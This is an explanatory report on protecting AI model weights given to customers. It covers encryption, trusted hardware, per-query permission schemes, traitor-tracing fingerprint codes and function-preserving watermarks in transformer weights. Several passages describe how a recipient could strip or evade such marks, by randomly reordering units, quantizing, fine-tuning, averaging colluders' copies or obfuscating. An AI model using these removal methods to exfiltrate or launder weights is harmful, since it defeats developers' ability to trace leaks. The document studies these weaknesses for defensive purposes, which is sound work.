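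Apple doesn't encrypt all of its own models either. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted weights in 368 of them. Some of the other 769 may also be unencrypted, because the test only recognised weights stored in certain ways. Apple also appears to send everyone the same files, since all 22 iPad models in one format were bit-for-bit identical to the iPhone versions. Many of these models do small jobs such as filtering text messages, so Apple may not think they need protecting.

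A more elaborate protection ties a model to one app, so that it gives useless answers without that app's key. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for models on phones, describes a tool called MMGuard that did this automatically for 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.4 seconds to an app's start time. But the code that checks the key also runs on the user's phone, where the user can alter it.

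### Keeping decrypted weights inside the chip

When Sun and colleagues told 12 companies that their models could leak, one replied that it was waiting for hardware that could protect them. Such hardware exists in the form of trusted execution environments, which NVIDIA's design for on-premises installations uses. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even someone with full control of the operating system shouldn't be able to see into. If the processor decrypts the weights only there, the customer can send questions and get answers without ever having the decrypted weights.

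On a phone, the difficulty is fitting a model into the protected memory. Many of the designs that Huang and colleagues review put only the most sensitive parts of a model there and leave the rest in ordinary memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a design for running a whole language model in TrustZone, the protected area of many phone chips. The design loads the weights in stages and enlarges the protected memory as needed.

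In a data centre, a separate service can check the customer's machine before releasing the key, as in NVIDIA's design. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such checks that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The customer's machine first requests a single-use code from a key server. The machine's processor, and its graphics chip if required, then produces signed evidence that includes the code and a measurement of the running software. The server checks the signatures and confirms that the certificates behind them have not been revoked. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the server locks the key so that only that running copy of the software can use it.

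The developer can also withdraw access later. This should stop the customer from getting the key again, but it can't recover weights that have already leaked.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers. Its public test suite has 91 checks, but they use made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so passing them only shows that the software follows the rules. Researchers have carried out physical attacks on chips of this kind, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to prevent them.

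Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a leading model sold with this sort of protection. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that customers could run Gemini in their own data centres on its Blackwell chips, which have a protected mode called confidential computing. Much of the announcement was about keeping customers' data private, but according to The Paypers' *nvidia teams up with google cloud to bring ai reasoning to businesses*, model owners can also protect their models from unauthorised access and tampering. NVIDIA has since made a similar claim about protecting prompts, models and data on rented machines in Google's public cloud. These are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own products, and they don't show how well the protection would stop a customer determined to extract the weights.

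A company can use confidential computing without protecting its weights from customers. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced in September 2026 that it was using the technique to hide customers' data from itself, according to Kerner. By contrast, an OPAQUE executive said the company's standard "protects the model from the customer".

Who runs the machines also matters. When Amazon began offering Anthropic's Claude on customers' premises in December 2026, the customer had to provide space, power and cooling, while Amazon installed and ran the equipment (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude on-premises*). The customer's staff may then have no administrator access to the computers that hold the weights. If the weights leaked, Amazon's staff would be possible suspects too.

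### Permission for every use

With a licence check at startup, a customer who has the key can ask as many questions as they like. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a model that anyone can download but that needs the owner's permission for each question. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. In the ideal version:

1. The user computes a short code from the question and sends it to the owner, which needn't reveal the question itself.
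2. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to turn the code into a token that is valid only for that question.
3. The user runs the model on the question and the token together. With a valid token, the answer is almost the same as the original model's. With an invalid one, it is much worse.

The obvious way to build this is to put a check in front of an ordinary model, but anyone with the files could simply delete the check. The check therefore has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues compare five ways of trying to achieve this or something close to it:

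| Construction | What it relies on | When it checks permission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Disguising the check in the software | Before the answer | A skilled attacker may undo the disguise |
| TEE-gated | A trusted execution environment | Before the answer | The owner must trust the chipmaker, and users need suitable machines |
| Cryptographic | Calculating with encrypted weights | Before the owner decrypts the answer | It takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation |
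| Melange | Hardware or encryption for a small core, disguise for the rest | Before the answer | Much of the model has only the disguise |
| OML 1.0 | Fingerprints, in the form of secret questions and answers | Afterwards | It can't prevent misuse, only detect it |

The cryptographic version uses fully homomorphic encryption, which, unlike ordinary encryption, keeps the weights encrypted even while the processor calculates with them. The result is an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt. But an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours, which is too slow to be useful for a large language model.

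The hardware version looks more practical now than when the paper was written. Graphics processors with trusted execution environments weren't yet on sale then, according to the paper, but OPAQUE's test and the Gemini installations show that they are now.

No version can be perfect, because a user can train a new model on the answers they have paid for. Cheng and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, about C(d + log(1/δ))/ε² answers are enough to train a copy with an average squared error of at most ε. Here d measures the model's complexity, δ is the chance that the copy's error exceeds ε, and C is a constant. Halving ε quadruples this number of answers. To prevent copying, an owner would therefore have to limit how many questions each user could ask.

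OML 1.0 is the only construction of the five that relies on fingerprints. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to secret questions. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Checkers send the secret questions to the hosts' public services. If a service gives the secret answer but the host hasn't reported that use, the host loses its deposit. A host that hides a fraction α of its traffic goes undetected after n questions with probability (1 − α)^n. If it hides a tenth, checkers who ask 30 questions will catch it about 96% of the time.

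Cheng (2025), in slides also titled *OML*, lists serious gaps, including that a host can use the model privately without being caught and that the owner can't take access back once a host has the weights. In the basic procedure, the owner plants one set of secret questions in the model before releasing it, so the questions serve as an ownership mark. The slides also cover hosts that merge their copies to weaken the fingerprints, which would make sense only if the copies differed. Planting a different set of questions in each host's copy could in principle help trace a leak.

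### What key records prove

Suppose a thousand customers receive the same weights, each with a separate key, and the weights then appear online. The developer's records show that 400 customers had requested their keys by then. If the encryption worked, the other 600 couldn't have decrypted their copies, so they are probably innocent. The records can't show which of the 400 leaked the weights, or whether the leak came from the developer's own staff. The request times don't help much either, because a thief may wait months before publishing the weights.

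Records from hardware checks can be more detailed. They could show which machine received the key and what software it was running, so the developer would know if a customer had started the model on an unexpected machine. But if a machine has no outside connection, the developer may have only one record, from the day of installation.

A key record can also point to the wrong company. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different app companies used the same model licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared. App developers often left licence files unprotected inside their apps, so the company that bought the licence might not have known about the others. Protected hardware reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the real chip or from an attacker who has stolen its signing key.

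Even an accurate record shows only that a customer could open the file at a certain time. Unlike AACS's sequence keys, these keys leave no mark in the decrypted weights that could link the copy online to that customer.

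## What theory says about marks and colluding recipients

Pay-television companies had a similar problem in the 1990s. They encrypted their broadcasts and gave each subscriber a decoder containing keys. If every decoder held the same keys, a subscriber could copy them into pirate decoders, and the company couldn't tell who had leaked them. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed schemes that help trace the source of such leaks, and cryptographers still call the subject "traitor tracing".

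Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* describes the simplest of these schemes. A decoder needs one key for each position in a list. The company has several possible keys for each position and gives every subscriber a different selection. When the company seizes a pirate decoder, it counts how many of the decoder's keys match each subscriber's and accuses the subscriber with the most matches.

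Suppose three subscribers pool their keys to build a pirate decoder, and the company has 12 possible keys for each position. One of the three must have supplied at least a third of the decoder's keys, while an innocent subscriber matches about a twelfth of them by chance. With 1,000 subscribers, about 80 positions are enough to keep the risk of accusing anyone innocent below one in a thousand.

The pirates can't avoid being traced by inventing keys, because an invented key doesn't decrypt anything, so every key in their decoder has to come from one of them. Marks in the contents of a file lack this protection, since a pirate who finds a mark can often overwrite it.

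### The marking assumption

In 1995, Boneh and Shaw designed marks for documents, software, music and video. Their "marking assumption" was that colluders can alter the mark only at positions where their copies differ. Where all their copies agree, colluders can't tell a piece of the mark from the rest of the file, so they leave it alone.

*On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption* traces the assumption to software, where changing arbitrary digits can break a program. The assumption also suits films with two versions of some scenes, because pirates who all have the same version of a scene have no other version to replace it with.

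Customers 613 and 614, the pair who could frame customer 612, have ten-bit numbers that agree on the first eight bits. Under the assumption, anything they produce will start with those eight bits, so the developer can narrow the search to the four customers whose numbers do. Other pairs leave no evidence. For example, customers 341 and 682 have the numbers 0101010101 and 1010101010, which differ in every bit, so together they can produce any customer's number.

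### Two colluders among three customers

A longer or cleverer code can make such accidents rare, but it can't rule them out. Boneh and Shaw proved this for marks made of zeros and ones, even with only three customers.

Say Alice's mark is 0011, Bob's is 0101 and Carol's is 1001. A copy leaks with the mark 0001, which matches the majority of the three marks at each position. The developer knows that two of the three colluded and wants to name one of the colluders.

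1. Take any two of the customers, such as Alice and Bob. Where their marks agree, the shared bit is also the majority, because two out of three is a majority. They can leave it as it is.
2. Where their marks differ, the marking assumption lets them choose either bit, so they can choose the majority.
3. Alice and Bob could therefore have made the leaked copy. By the same reasoning, so could Alice and Carol, or Bob and Carol.
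4. If the developer accuses Alice, the culprits may be Bob and Carol. Accusing Bob or Carol is no safer. If the developer accuses nobody, two leakers get away.

None of these steps depends on the length of the marks, so a million bits would be no better than four. Using more than two versions at each position can help, but only if colluders must use a version they received. Blayer and Tassa note that even then, certainty requires more versions than there are colluders. If colluders can instead blank out a position where all three copies differ, the proof works for any number of versions.

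The developer therefore has to accept some risk of error, and can only decide how small to make it.

### Tardos's code

Boneh and Shaw found codes that make the risk as small as the developer likes, but the codes were very long. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos presented a much shorter one in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes*, with a length of roughly the square root of theirs. It works like this:

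1. For each position, the developer picks a secret probability p. Values near 0 and 1 are the most likely.
2. Each customer gets a 1 at that position with probability p, and a 0 otherwise.
3. When a copy leaks, the developer looks at the positions where it has a 1. A customer who also has a 1 there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and a customer who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.
4. The developer accuses every customer whose total is above a fixed threshold.

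If p is 0.1, for example, a customer with a matching 1 gains 3 points, and a customer with a 0 loses a third of a point. Only a tenth of customers have a 1 there, so sharing it is fairly suspicious. An innocent customer's expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. As the code gets longer, innocent scores stay around zero while the colluders' combined score keeps growing.

For up to c colluders, and a chance e of accusing any particular innocent customer, Tardos's code has a length of

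100 × c² × ln(1/e),

with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. If e is one in a million, ln(1/e) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14. Three colluders then require 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 positions, and ten require 100 × 100 × 14 = 140,000. To identify one careless leaker among 1,000 customers, the developer needs ten.

If 1,000 customers are tested and each innocent customer has a one-in-a-million chance of being accused, the chance of accusing any innocent customer is just below one in a thousand.

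The figure for three colluders is slightly uncertain because researchers disagree about whether Tardos's proof covers coalitions that small. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2006) say in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that it covers coalitions of seven or more. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) say in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* that it covers two or more. The disagreement hardly matters now, because Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a shorter code works for two or more colluders.

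### Shorter codes, and how short they can get

Škorić and other researchers changed the scoring so that positions with a 0 in the leaked copy also count. Laarhoven and de Weger combined this scoring with a tighter proof by Blayer and Tassa, which reduced the constant from 100 to 23.79, and to about 4.93 for very large coalitions.

Tardos had already proved that the code's length must grow with c² × ln(1/e), so no code can improve on his by more than a constant factor. If the number of colluders doubles, the code has to be about four times as long. Later researchers found that the constant multiplying c² × ln(1/e) can't go below 2 for large coalitions, and Laarhoven (2014), in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, showed how to reach that limit.

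For an error of one in a million per innocent customer, the lengths are:

| Code | Constant | 3 colluders | 10 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original code | 100 | 12,600 | 140,000 |
| Shorter code for two or more colluders | 23.79 | About 2,960 | About 32,900 |
| The same code as coalitions become very large | 4.93 | Does not apply | Roughly 6,800 |
| Lower limit for any code as coalitions become very large | 2 | Does not apply | Roughly 2,800 |

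The last two figures are only a rough guide for ten colluders, because ten is not a very large coalition. Codes may also work better than anyone has proved. In Blayer and Tassa's simulations, a constant below 8 was usually enough, which would mean about 11,000 positions for ten colluders.

Even the shorter codes are hard to fit in a film. According to Škorić and colleagues, a typical system can reliably read about seven bits per minute of video, so a two-hour film holds 840 bits. A 2,960-bit code would need a film about seven hours long. A model with 100 billion weights has far more room. Even if every position in a 140,000-bit code took up 1,000 weights, the mark would affect only 0.14% of the model.

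### What the code guarantees

Tardos's guarantee against accusing an innocent customer holds however many others collude, but the guarantee of catching a colluder holds only if there are at most c of them. If the developer plans for three colluders and there are ten, the likely failure is that nobody gets accused, which is much better than accusing an innocent customer.

"Catching someone" means catching at least one colluder. No scheme can guarantee catching them all, because a coalition can build its copy almost entirely from one member's, leaving little to connect the others to it. Laarhoven calls this the "scapegoat" strategy. The developer would have to find the rest through an ordinary investigation, perhaps with help from the one who was caught.

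Tardos also made the chance of missing every colluder extremely small. For ten colluders, it is below 10^−15, far lower than the chance of accusing an innocent customer. Blayer and Tassa think that for films, accusing an innocent customer should be the less likely error. A pirate who gets away with copying one film will probably copy another, so they suggest a studio could accept missing the pirates half the time in return for a shorter code. This makes less sense for AI models, because a developer may have only one leak to investigate and models have plenty of room for a longer code.

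A coalition can also be a single person. Laarhoven and de Weger count copies instead of people, so somebody who holds several differently marked copies counts as several colluders. If a developer marked a separate copy for each of a customer's 50 machines, one employee with access to all of them could act as a coalition of 50. By the formula, tracing a coalition of that size takes a code 25 times as long as tracing a coalition of ten. Giving the customer the same copy for every machine would avoid this, but the mark would no longer show which machine a leaked copy came from.

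### Why weights strain the assumption

Long before computers existed, publishers put small errors into unimportant decimals of logarithm tables, with different errors in each copy, according to *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010). If an owner sold a copy illegally, the publisher could use the errors to identify them. Several owners could find the errors by comparing their tables. A single owner could also have rounded off the last decimal of every entry, without knowing where the errors were, and still had a table good enough for many purposes.

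Weights have the same problem. The marking assumption is false for individual weights because a recipient can change every number in the file by quantizing or fine-tuning the model, including numbers that are identical in all the copies. The recipient doesn't need a second copy or any knowledge of the mark to do this.

The assumption that colluders can't erase a bit on which their copies agree might still hold for a mark spread over many weights. If each bit of the code depends on a slight pattern across thousands of weights, rounding will disturb every weight but may leave the pattern readable. DeepMarks, an early scheme for tracing copies of neural networks, spreads its anti-collusion code in this way. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that used codes based on Tardos's. But whether the assumption holds depends on how well the developer has hidden each bit, and Tardos's proof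 can't settle that because it takes the assumption as its starting point.

Marks in a model's answers may fit the assumption better. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), colluding hosts ask all their models the same question and look for differences in the answers, so they don't notice a secret answer that all the models share.

Some codes still work when the assumption fails at some positions. The easier case is an erased position, where the developer can see that the mark has become unreadable. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), which is about marking model-generated text, points out that Tardos's code doesn't withstand erasures but a later code by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery does.

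An altered position is worse, because it looks like good evidence and may point to the wrong customer. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, constructed a code that still works if colluders alter about one in 75 of the positions on which they agree. Its length still grows roughly with the square of the number of colluders. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) extended this to any fraction below a half. Half is about the limit, because colluders who could flip half the bits at random would leave no usable evidence.

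If quantization altered 5% of the positions, the first of these codes would lose its guarantee but the second would keep it. Both papers use the codes to prove limits on what people can safely do with data, not to catch leakers, but they show that the marking assumption doesn't have to hold perfectly. A developer would need experiments on real models to find out how many positions a determined leaker can alter.

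Colluders can also blend numbers, which they can't do with keys. If one customer's copy has a weight of 0.30 and another's has 0.34, they can publish 0.32, which neither of them received. Vorobyev studies this problem for marks in multimedia, where colluders may also add noise. Earlier work had proved that no code for such marks can resist every linear combination of the copies once colluders add noise. Codes do exist for the common case of a plain average, but colluders can instead mix the copies in unequal proportions.

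### Marks in programs that must behave identically

A single recipient could also try to rewrite the whole model. In *On the (im)possibility of obfuscating programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) showed that, for programs in general, no mark can survive such a rewrite if two conditions hold.

The first condition is that a marked program gives exactly the same output as the original for every input. The second is that an indistinguishability obfuscator exists. This tool scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.

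Suppose a developer makes 1,000 marked copies of a program, all with the same length and the same outputs. A leaker scrambles one copy with the obfuscator and publishes the result. If the developer could still read the mark efficiently, they could also tell the scrambled copies apart efficiently, which the obfuscator prevents by definition. Scrambling must therefore remove the mark, even if the leaker doesn't know where it was and has no second copy.

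When Barak and colleagues first presented their work in 2001, nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 how to build one whose security rests on well-studied cryptographic assumptions, but their construction is far too slow for a program the size of a large neural network.

A model's weights and the software that runs them form a program, so the result applies to some marked models. Researchers have made copies of transformers, the networks behind most language models, that differ in their weights but compute the same function. In practice, rounding may cause tiny differences in the outputs, so these copies meet the first condition only approximately. If an obfuscator exists, nobody can prove that marks in such copies will survive every efficient attack. But obfuscation isn't a practical way for an ordinary thief to remove the marks, because the obfuscated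 model would run too slowly. A simpler re-encoding is a much more realistic threat.

In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (2016), Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues relaxed the first condition by letting the marked program give wrong outputs on a fraction of inputs so tiny that a user would practically never come across one. They could then prove the opposite result for certain cryptographic programs. Their method uses the obfuscator that had made marking impossible. If such an obfuscator exists, nobody can efficiently remove the mark and still have a program that works on even a small fraction of inputs.

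Goyal, Kim and colleagues also accept small differences in behaviour. In *Watermarking Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives* (2019), they marked programs that sign or decrypt messages, without needing an obfuscator, and their marks withstand collusion. In *Beyond Software Watermarking* (2021), Goyal and colleagues criticised the usual definition of success. Earlier schemes were guaranteed to find the mark only in a program that reproduced the original's complete outputs. The guarantee did not cover a program that computed just a quarter of each output, even though that could be enough to break the system the watermark was meant to protect. Their scheme traces any program useful enough to do such damage.

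An AI developer would want that stronger guarantee, because a stolen model that is slightly worse than the original is still worth stealing. But none of these proofs covers neural networks. Cohen and colleagues' main example is a pseudorandom function, which turns inputs into outputs that look random to anyone without its key. Even a million outputs don't help anyone predict the next one, so a thief has to use the marked program or something derived from it. A neural network is useful because its outputs follow patterns, so a thief with enough of them can train a new model to imitate it. The new model needn't contain any of the marked weights.

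The idea of letting copies behave slightly differently does carry over to AI models. Most users wouldn't notice if a chatbot gave a strange answer to one question in a billion, so an AI developer has little reason to make every copy behave identically. Without a proof that such a mark survives, though, the developer has to test whether it does.

### Framing a customer

All these codes protect innocent customers from other customers, but not from the developer, which has every copy because it makes them all. If one of the developer's employees leaks the copy made for customer 614, the mark will correctly identify the copy, but customer 614 will get the blame. A dishonest developer could also frame a customer this way on purpose.

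This also lets guilty customers claim that the developer leaked their copy, and a court would have to decide whom to believe. The code's error rate of one in a million doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers only mistakes in reading the mark.

Pfitzmann and Schunter proposed a solution in *Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (1996). The seller never sees the finished copy:

1. The customer chooses a secret number and gives the seller a commitment to it. This works like a sealed envelope, in that the customer can't change the number and the seller can't read it.
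2. The two sides carry out a joint cryptographic computation. The seller puts in the unmarked file, and the customer puts in the secret number. The customer receives a copy marked with the number, and the seller learns neither the number nor the marked copy.
3. If that copy leaks, the seller extracts the number from it.
4. The seller shows the number to a judge, who checks it against the commitment.

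The seller couldn't have known the number before the leak, so it couldn't have framed the customer by making the leaked copy itself. The customer can therefore no longer blame the seller.

Combining this with Tardos's code takes some care. Normally the seller generates every customer's mark, but here it mustn't know the whole of any mark. Customers also mustn't learn the secret probabilities, because knowing them would make it easier to disguise a copy. *Communication optimal Tardos based asymmetric fingerprinting* describes a scheme based on Tardos codes and proves it secure.

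For large files, that scheme also sends only slightly more data than the file itself. A protocol that sent ten times the file's size would need to transfer two terabytes to deliver a 200-gigabyte model. But the scheme relies on homomorphic encryption, so computation may be a bigger obstacle than data transfer.

Marking might make an AI model slightly worse, and a developer who can't see the finished copy can't test it before delivery. The customer would have to test it, or the developer would have to trust that a marking method that worked on other copies had worked on this one.

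The protection also ends if the developer gains access to the customer's copy. If the developer's engineers maintain the customer's machines, they may be able to copy the marked weights after delivery, and the customer can again claim that an engineer did so.

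## Experiments with copies that compute the same function

A game plays the same for every buyer even when each buyer's executable is unique. The closest published equivalent in AI is a set of model copies that have different weights but give the same answers. Such copies would also be easier to test, because if they all compute the same function, a developer who has tested one has practically tested them all.

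### Two units that trade places

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. A tiny network might have one input and two units, A and B. Unit A multiplies the input by 2 and unit B multiplies it by 5. The output is 3 times A's result plus 4 times B's. (Real units also apply a simple curve to their results, which makes no difference here.) If the input is 1, the output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26.

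The weight file for this network contains 2, 5, 3, 4. If the developer lists B before A, it contains 5, 2, 4, 3, and the output is 4 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 26. Every position in the file now holds a different number, but the network gives the same output as before for every input. The developer could give the first file to Alice and the second to Bob, and the order of the units would show whose copy had leaked.

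When a unit moves, all its connections have to move with it. If the developer swapped the 2 and the 5 but left the 3 and the 4 where they were, the output would be 23.

Two units have only two possible orders, but ten have 3.6 million. Each layer of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel and can trade places like A and B. The 32 heads have about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders.

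Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, describe several ways to change a transformer's weights without changing what it computes:

- **Reordering.** Attention heads can trade places within a layer, and so can the units in the layer's other main part, the feed-forward network. The developer can also reorder the list of numbers that represents each token, but must then make matching changes throughout the model.
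- **Paired scaling.** The developer multiplies some weights by a number and divides the weights that use their results by the same number. In the tiny network, A's weights of 2 and 3 could become 4 and 1.5, because both pairs multiply to 6.
- **Paired matrix changes.** To decide how much attention one token should pay to another, the model compares two lists of numbers, a "query" and a "key". Rotating both by the same angle doesn't affect the comparison, just as turning a clock on the wall doesn't affect the angle between its hands.

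In practice the answers match almost perfectly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Scaling the weights also rounds them.

### An identifier in the order of the units

Fernandez and colleagues, who worked at Meta and the French research institute Inria, wanted to trace a leaked model to a particular user. Most earlier methods trained the mark into the weights, which would be too expensive to repeat for every user of a large model. Their method needs no training:

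1. For each part of each layer that will hold a piece of the mark, the developer randomly picks a fixed set of equivalent versions, such as 16 different orders of the attention heads.
2. Sixteen versions can represent four bits, since 2^4 = 16. The developer gives each customer an identifier and cuts it into four-bit pieces. Each piece determines which of the 16 versions goes into one part of that customer's copy.
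3. When a copy leaks, the developer applies each of the 16 versions to the original weights and checks which result is closest to the leaked weights. This recovers four bits.
4. After doing this for every part, the developer compares the recovered identifier with the register of customers. If it is close enough to one customer's, the developer has a match. Otherwise the developer names nobody.

In their example, a model has 32 layers with two choices per layer, one for the attention heads and one for the feed-forward units. Each choice encodes four bits, so the identifier has 32 × 2 × 4 = 256 bits, enough for about 10^77 different copies.

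Ten bits are enough to distinguish a thousand customers, so the remaining bits can make the mark more reliable. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues used 256 versions for each choice, so each piece of the identifier was one eight-bit byte. An unrelated model would match a given byte by chance one time in 256. With 64-byte identifiers, they calculate that its chance of matching eight bytes of a customer's identifier is about one in 100 million, after allowing for the number of customers. The developer can therefore still identify a copy after most of its mark has been lost.

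To use the method, the developer must have the leaked file and must have kept the original weights for comparison. Querying a leaked model can't reveal which copy it is, because every copy is designed to give the same answers.

### What the marks survived

Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model. They made 100 marked copies, damaged them in various ways and counted how many bytes of the identifier they could still read. They fine-tuned only one copy.

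To save time, most comparisons used only 100 rows from each table of weights. The numbers in brackets are from a full comparison, which took about 20 minutes.

| Type of mark | Bytes in identifier | Bytes read after strong noise | After 3-bit quantization | After 50% pruning | After fine-tuning | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 64 | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% | 0.20% |
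| Paired scaling | 64 | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% | 0.24% |
| Paired matrix changes | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.18% |
| All of them together | 160 | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% | 1.77% |

Nearly all the errors came from the shortcut. Even the worst result in the table, 51.4%, is far more than a developer needs to identify a customer. A developer investigating a real leak could also easily spend the 20 minutes.

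The noise test was probably harsher than anything a leaker would try. The noise was much larger than a typical weight in a language model, so it very likely ruined the model, although Fernandez and colleagues don't report how well the noisy copies worked. The fine-tuning result is the least certain because it comes from a single copy.

Fine-tuning and quantization shift every weight a little, but they rarely make one unit look like another, so the order of the units usually survives. In the tiny network, suppose the leaked file starts with 4.7 and 2.2 instead of 5 and 2. The developer can still tell that B comes first, because 4.7 is much closer to 5 than to 2.

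The last column shows how often a marked copy predicted a different next token from the original in 1,000 passages of 256 tokens each. The rate was higher further into a text, and paired scaling changed 2.5% of predictions at the end of 1,024-token passages. Fernandez and colleagues consider this harmless because the new predictions are still likely tokens. They didn't run standard ability tests on the marked copies, but such small changes are unlikely to matter to a customer.

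Marking also takes little computation. On two processor cores, without a graphics processor, reordering a model with 70 billion weights took 37 seconds, paired scaling took 18 seconds and paired matrix changes took 106 seconds. At that rate, a developer could reorder copies for a thousand customers in about ten hours, or apply all three changes in less than two days.

### When the recipient re-encodes the copy

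The mark's greatest advantage is that the developer can add it by rearranging the weights without making the model any worse, but a customer can remove it in the same way. Fernandez and colleagues admit that their marks are not robust against "a malicious user who knows the method", who could re-encode the model without making it worse. The developer could still show that the copy was unauthorized, but "without knowing the leaker".

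If a customer puts the units into a completely random order, the result is equally likely whichever copy the customer started with, so no method of reading the mark can identify that copy. Keeping the list of versions secret doesn't help, because the customer can reorder the units without knowing which order the developer chose. Barak and colleagues' proof that some marks can't survive rewriting relied on an impractically slow obfuscator, but an ordinary reordering is enough to remove this mark.

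Combining several types of change gives some protection, because a customer who undoes only one type leaves the others readable. Removing the whole mark requires knowing about every type, but the published paper describes them all, and other researchers had already used reordering and scaling to attack marks in image networks.

The bytes read from a thoroughly re-encoded copy are essentially random, so the developer will probably find no matching identifier and is very unlikely to accuse an innocent customer.

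Fernandez and colleagues also expect the method to make collusion harder, because the copies' weights differ so much that customers who compare them will struggle to work out what the developer changed. They didn't test this, but simply averaging the copies would probably damage the model. In the tiny network, the average of Alice's and Bob's files is 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, which gives an output of 24.5 instead of 26. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues' image classifiers worked about as well after averaging, but averaging differently ordered copies would combine unrelated units. Even so, this protection adds little, because one customer can remove the mark alone.

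In a later thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez (2025) argues that watermarks in AI-generated images, sound and text should aim to dissuade 99% of people, not stop everyone. Fernandez borrows a motto that Hollywood used for DRM, "keep honest people honest". The argument works less well for weights, because most customers were never going to leak the model and a single leaker among a thousand can do all the damage. Fernandez also says that attacking an invisible watermark always damages the content, but a model can be re-encoded with practically no loss.

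The method could still catch a careless leaker. It might have traced the customer's employee who posted Mistral's model, if the copy had contained such a mark and the employee hadn't thought to re-encode it.

Other research supports the claim that a re-encoded model remains recognizable. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) multiplies weight matrices from the attention layers in combinations that reordering and scaling don't affect, and uses the results as the model's signature. *FNF* (2026) looks at which units respond together to the same input, which also stays the same when someone rearranges the weights. It can also link models of different sizes from the same family, such as Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B.

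But these methods identify only the model, not the recipient, because copies that differ only by re-encoding all look the same to them.

### Adding an error-correcting code

Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, tried to make the mark harder to remove. They used only reordering, because an order is easier to read from slightly damaged weights than an exact scaling factor is. They protected the identifier with a Reed-Solomon code, the type of error-correcting code that lets phones read damaged QR codes.

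Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, has 33 places where the developer can choose an order: two in each of its 16 layers and one for the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The code turns the customer's identifier into 33 symbols, and each symbol determines the order at one place.

Only a tiny fraction of the possible orders correspond to a symbol. If a customer randomly reorders the units at one place, the result will almost certainly be an order the developer would never have used, so the developer knows that this place has been tampered with and can ignore it. The developer can recover the identifier as long as

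2E + S ≤ n − k.

Here n is the number of places, k is the number of symbols in the identifier before encoding, S is the number of places the developer knows are damaged, and E is the number of damaged places the developer doesn't know about. Unnoticed damage counts double because the developer has to find it as well as correct it.

For Llama 3.2 1B, n is 33 and k is 1. Each of the 33 places in effect contains the whole identifier, so the developer can lose 32 of them and still recover it from the one left intact. There are about 16.8 million possible identifiers.

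Luan and colleagues also use only orders that move every unit from its original position. If some units stayed in place in every copy, customers who compared copies could spot them and learn part of the original arrangement.

To read the column order of a leaked copy, the developer pairs each of its columns of weights with a column in the original so that the total difference is as small as possible. Luan and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct order if the two most similar columns in the original differ by more than twice the largest change to any column. This matching is also faster than trying every version. It took 34 seconds for Llama 2 7B, while Fernandez and colleagues' method for reading a reordering took 423 seconds when Luan and colleagues ran it.

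Their method also works with grouped-query attention, a design in many newer models in which several query heads share one key head. When reordering heads, the developer has to keep those that share a key head together, which the earlier method didn't account for.

They tested six models with between 1 billion and 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families:

| What happens to the copy | Extent of the test | Result |
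|---|---|---|
| Quantization to as few as 2 bits, pruning of up to 70%, or fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens | 78 tests across six models | Every identifier recovered |
| Paired scaling and paired matrix changes | Ten times at every place in every model | Every order read correctly |
| Random reordering at as many places as the code can correct | 2 million attempts on each of two models | Every identifier recovered |
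| Random reordering at every place | 2 million attempts on each of two models | No identifier recovered, and no other customer's identifier produced |

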